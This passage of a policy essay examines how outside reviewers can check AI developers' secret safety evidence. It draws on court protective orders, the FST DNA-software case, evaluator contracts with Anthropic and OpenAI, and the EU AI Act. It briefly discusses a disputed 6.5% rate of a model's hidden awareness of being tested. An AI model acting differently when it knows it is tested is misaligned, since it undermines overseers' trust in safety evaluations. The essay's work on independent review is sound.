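The *Monsanto* ruling also depended on the confidentiality terms in force when the company submitted its data. Monsanto had a possible claim over data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but none over data it submitted knowing that the agency could disclose it. This gives a developer and a reviewer reason to agree on publication rights before the work starts.

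Contracts can protect far more information than trade-secret law does. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Such a term lets the developer object to a sentence without showing that it contains a trade secret.

### Secret software in court

Courts have long had to let one side in a lawsuit examine the other's secrets. A US federal judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees confidential material and how they use it. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases with detailed rules for source code. The owner puts the code on an offline computer in a secured room, where the other side's experts can read and search it. They can't copy it to any device, and may request paper copies only of limited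 portions they need for the case. The owner may watch them, but only to prevent copying. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may also have to stay out of related patent drafting until two years after the case ends.

Criminal courts have faced a harder version of this problem with software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular suspect. A defendant may want to know how the software produces its estimate.

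New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program for analysing DNA evidence, and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, defence teams asked to have experts examine the code, even under a protective order, without success. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read it. He found an undisclosed function that discarded data from some locations in the DNA. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Jeanna Matthews and colleagues measured the function's effect on the city's own validation samples. They found that 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) triggered it, and that it skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

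The protective order kept the code from everyone else, including defendants whose cases had relied on the same program. In October 2017 the judge lifted the order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. A reviewer who could see the code but not publish anything about it would have left those defendants no better informed.

Cybergenetics, the private company that owns the competing program TrueAllele, has fought harder to protect its code. In 2015 a California appeals court ruled for the company in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, holding that the defendant had received extensive information about the method and had not shown why he also needed the code. But in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order in *State v. Pickett*. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried a \$1 million penalty for a leak.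 At ten lines an hour, a rate discussed in the case, one person would need eight and a half years to read the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code.

Cybergenetics argued that testing the program on known samples gives better evidence of its reliability than reading its code. People make the same argument for black-box testing of AI models, and it is reasonable. But the New Jersey judges pointed to faults that others had found in similar software once they could read the code.

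The comparison with an AI model holds best for the analysis code. A filter that let through scenarios mentioning a test, or a hook at the wrong token, is the same kind of fault as FST's hidden function, and a competent programmer could find it by reading the code in a locked source-code room. But nobody can tell what a checkpoint does by reading its weights, so the reviewer has to run it, and the room allows only reading.

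The developer also faces no comparable legal pressure. A judge can exclude evidence if the owner of the method refuses to disclose it, and a defendant facing prison has a strong claim to see it. The 6.5% figure isn't evidence in a criminal case, so a reviewer gets only what the developer agrees to share. Judge Caproni could unseal FST with little risk because it was a public agency's program that the city had already stopped using for new cases. Unsealing Mythos Preview would make a dangerous model available to anyone.

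### The dispute of October 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who described strict demands as recently as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from those demands.

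According to those people, the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators. The court model suggests a sensible limit on the observers, letting them prevent copying but not tell the company what the reviewer is finding.

Another idea was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot. Under this rule, a similar exercise would need four separate teams, which would be difficult to staff. The rule would also shrink the already small pool of reviewers for interpretability findings.

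Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That is narrower than the approval it had required from METR in June. Reuters had also seen a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

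Anthropic announced that it had given METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without approval, as METR can, but receive less information than METR, which is in the third.

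This arrangement is weakest for disputed findings, where it is most needed. A critic who doubts the 6.5% is unlikely to have worked with Anthropic before, and a recount is a narrow investigation. For both reasons, the critic would start in the first tier and would need Anthropic's permission to publish that Anthropic had miscounted. The architecture rule is less of an obstacle, because a reviewer can recount without knowing the layer number if Anthropic's engineers place the hook and show that it reproduces the four printed examples.

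A developer may also ask for time to fix findings before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. The delay makes sense for a security hole, but a developer can write a correction for a wrong percentage in a few days.

Evaluators with full editorial control still face some pressure, because they want the developer to invite them back. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings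 and protection from retaliation.

### The terms of the November pilots

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators, a month later, put some of these points in writing. Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can review the report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee comes closest to a judge who sees both the secret evidence and the argument, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

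Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. For a finding like Anthropic's, this rule could do more damage than any redaction, because Anthropic may never have released the early version of Mythos Preview that the 6.5% figure comes from. Under Transluce's terms, a reviewer could recount the figure on the right checkpoint and then be barred from publishing the result, while the developer's number stayed in print. An exception for models on which the developer has published the disputed result would solve this.

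Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is valuable but hard to enforce, because it depends on OpenAI's motive. The evidence that best explains a failure is often a detail of training, which is also what a rival would most like to know. A developer can therefore redact it for an honest commercial reason, and the reader loses the same information as if the developer had wanted to hide the finding.

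Apollo Research is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

The rule on staff interviews is similar. It requires OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof, but if OpenAI declines to attest a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. If a reviewer's only evidence that a second verbalizer gave 3% was an analyst's memory, the reviewer could still report that the company had declined to confirm a statement about other verbalizers, and readers would know what was in doubt.

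Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. If two assessors' reports don't mention redactions, the reasons may therefore differ.

### What statutes add

Article 92 of the EU AI Act contains the strongest legal power to examine a model. It lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested aren't enough to determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, it has had the power to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover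 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations. An interface that returns activations seems to fit "further appropriate technical means", and the scripts behind the 6.5% are source code on any ordinary reading, so the Commission has a good argument that its power covers model internals. But a provider could contest whether the Act covers an early checkpoint that never reached the European market. A critic also can't start the process and would have to persuade the scientific panel or the AI Office that the finding bears on compliance or on a systemic risk. A miscounted percentage might not be enough.

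Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including appointed experts, to protect the trade secrets and source code they see, except in cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct in the public interest. The authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. An expert appointed under Article 92 could have better access than any embedded evaluator, but the public might see only a conclusion.

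California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, gives outsiders no access to models. As enacted, it requires large developers to report how far they used third-party evaluators, but not to hire any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. This rule covers the developer's own documents, but a reviewer could copy it into a contract almost unchanged. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

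An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois, helps with an interpretability dispute only if the audit covers the evidence for the finding as well as the company's paperwork. An auditor can mostly use policies, records and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety plan. Activations become relevant when the plan relies on an interpretability result, for example if the developer cited a low rate of hidden test awareness as a reason to trust its safety tests.

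US law also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. A reviewer who found that a developer had knowingly published a false safety claim might be able to rely on this protection.

### Judging a redacted report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available example of a report with its key evidence missing. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that redactions existed, and say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe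 without revealing the redacted information.

METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas Reuters had described narrower redactions in October. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, so it began before Anthropic announced the terms Reuters described and may have run under older ones.

The redactions affected some of METR's conclusions more than others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can judge that claim fairly well because it has a definition, a range and a comparison with an earlier period. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Readers have little basis for judging that claim because Anthropic redacted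 the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A reader might suspect that a developer hides mainly what embarrasses it. How much suspicion is reasonable depends on the redaction rule. Let $U$ mean that the hidden evidence is unfavourable to the developer and $F$ that it is favourable, and suppose that the developer redacts unfavourable evidence with probability $a$ and favourable evidence with probability $b$. After seeing a redaction, the odds are

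$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{redacted})}{P(F \mid \text{redacted})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(F)} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

A developer may redact unfavourable evidence with probability $a$ and favourable evidence with probability $b$. If it redacts only what is secret, $a = b$ and readers learn nothing from the redaction. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, a reader who first gave a 20% chance to unfavourable evidence should now give it 43%. If a reviewer can say whether the hidden evidence is favourable, readers don't have to guess. METR published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic on the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

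A report can also leave out evidence without redacting it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's report of February 2026, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. The report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions, which gives readers more to rely on.

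Suppose a reviewer recounts the 6.5%, and the published report contains only the sentence "We could not reproduce the figure" and two blacked-out pages. A reader can't tell whether the checkpoint was wrong, the grader was too lenient or a new verbalizer disagreed. Now suppose the report instead contains the following invented details. The reviewer re-ran the original verbalizer on the original transcripts and got 4.1%, outside the 0.9-point tolerance that both sides had set beforehand. Nearly all of the gap came from counting shared turns once per branch. Anthropic declined to let the reviewer train a second verbalizer. It also redacted the layer, the exact number of turns and a paragraph about the verbalizer's training. Of these redactions, only the paragraph bears on whether 4.1% is itself too high.

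The second version gives a competitor almost nothing. Even the number of turns need not be exact. If the report gives it as "more than 10,000", and those turns are worth at least 2,700 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the 95% range around 4.1% is at most

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.041 \times 0.959}{2700}} \approx 0.75 \text{ points}$$

on either side.

At a minimum, a reader needs these things to judge a redacted report:

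- the claim under review, in the developer's published words, and a hash or other identifier for the checkpoint
- whether the reviewer did a re-run, a rebuild or an independent test
- the result with its range, and the tolerance that both sides agreed before the work began
- what the reviewer asked for and did not get, including any staff statement that the developer declined to attest
- for each redaction, the kind of information and the reason (commercial, security or privacy)
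- which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and which way that evidence points
- any important evidence that the report leaves out without marking a redaction
- who has read the unredacted version, and how long the developer must keep it
- who paid, who had to approve the text, and what the reviewer changed at the developer's request
- the developer's reply

A developer is most likely to resist disclosing which way the hidden evidence points, and sometimes it will be right that even this reveals a method. In that case, a second reviewer, chosen by the first reviewer or a critic and bound by the same confidentiality, could read the full version and publish one sentence on whether the conclusion follows from it.
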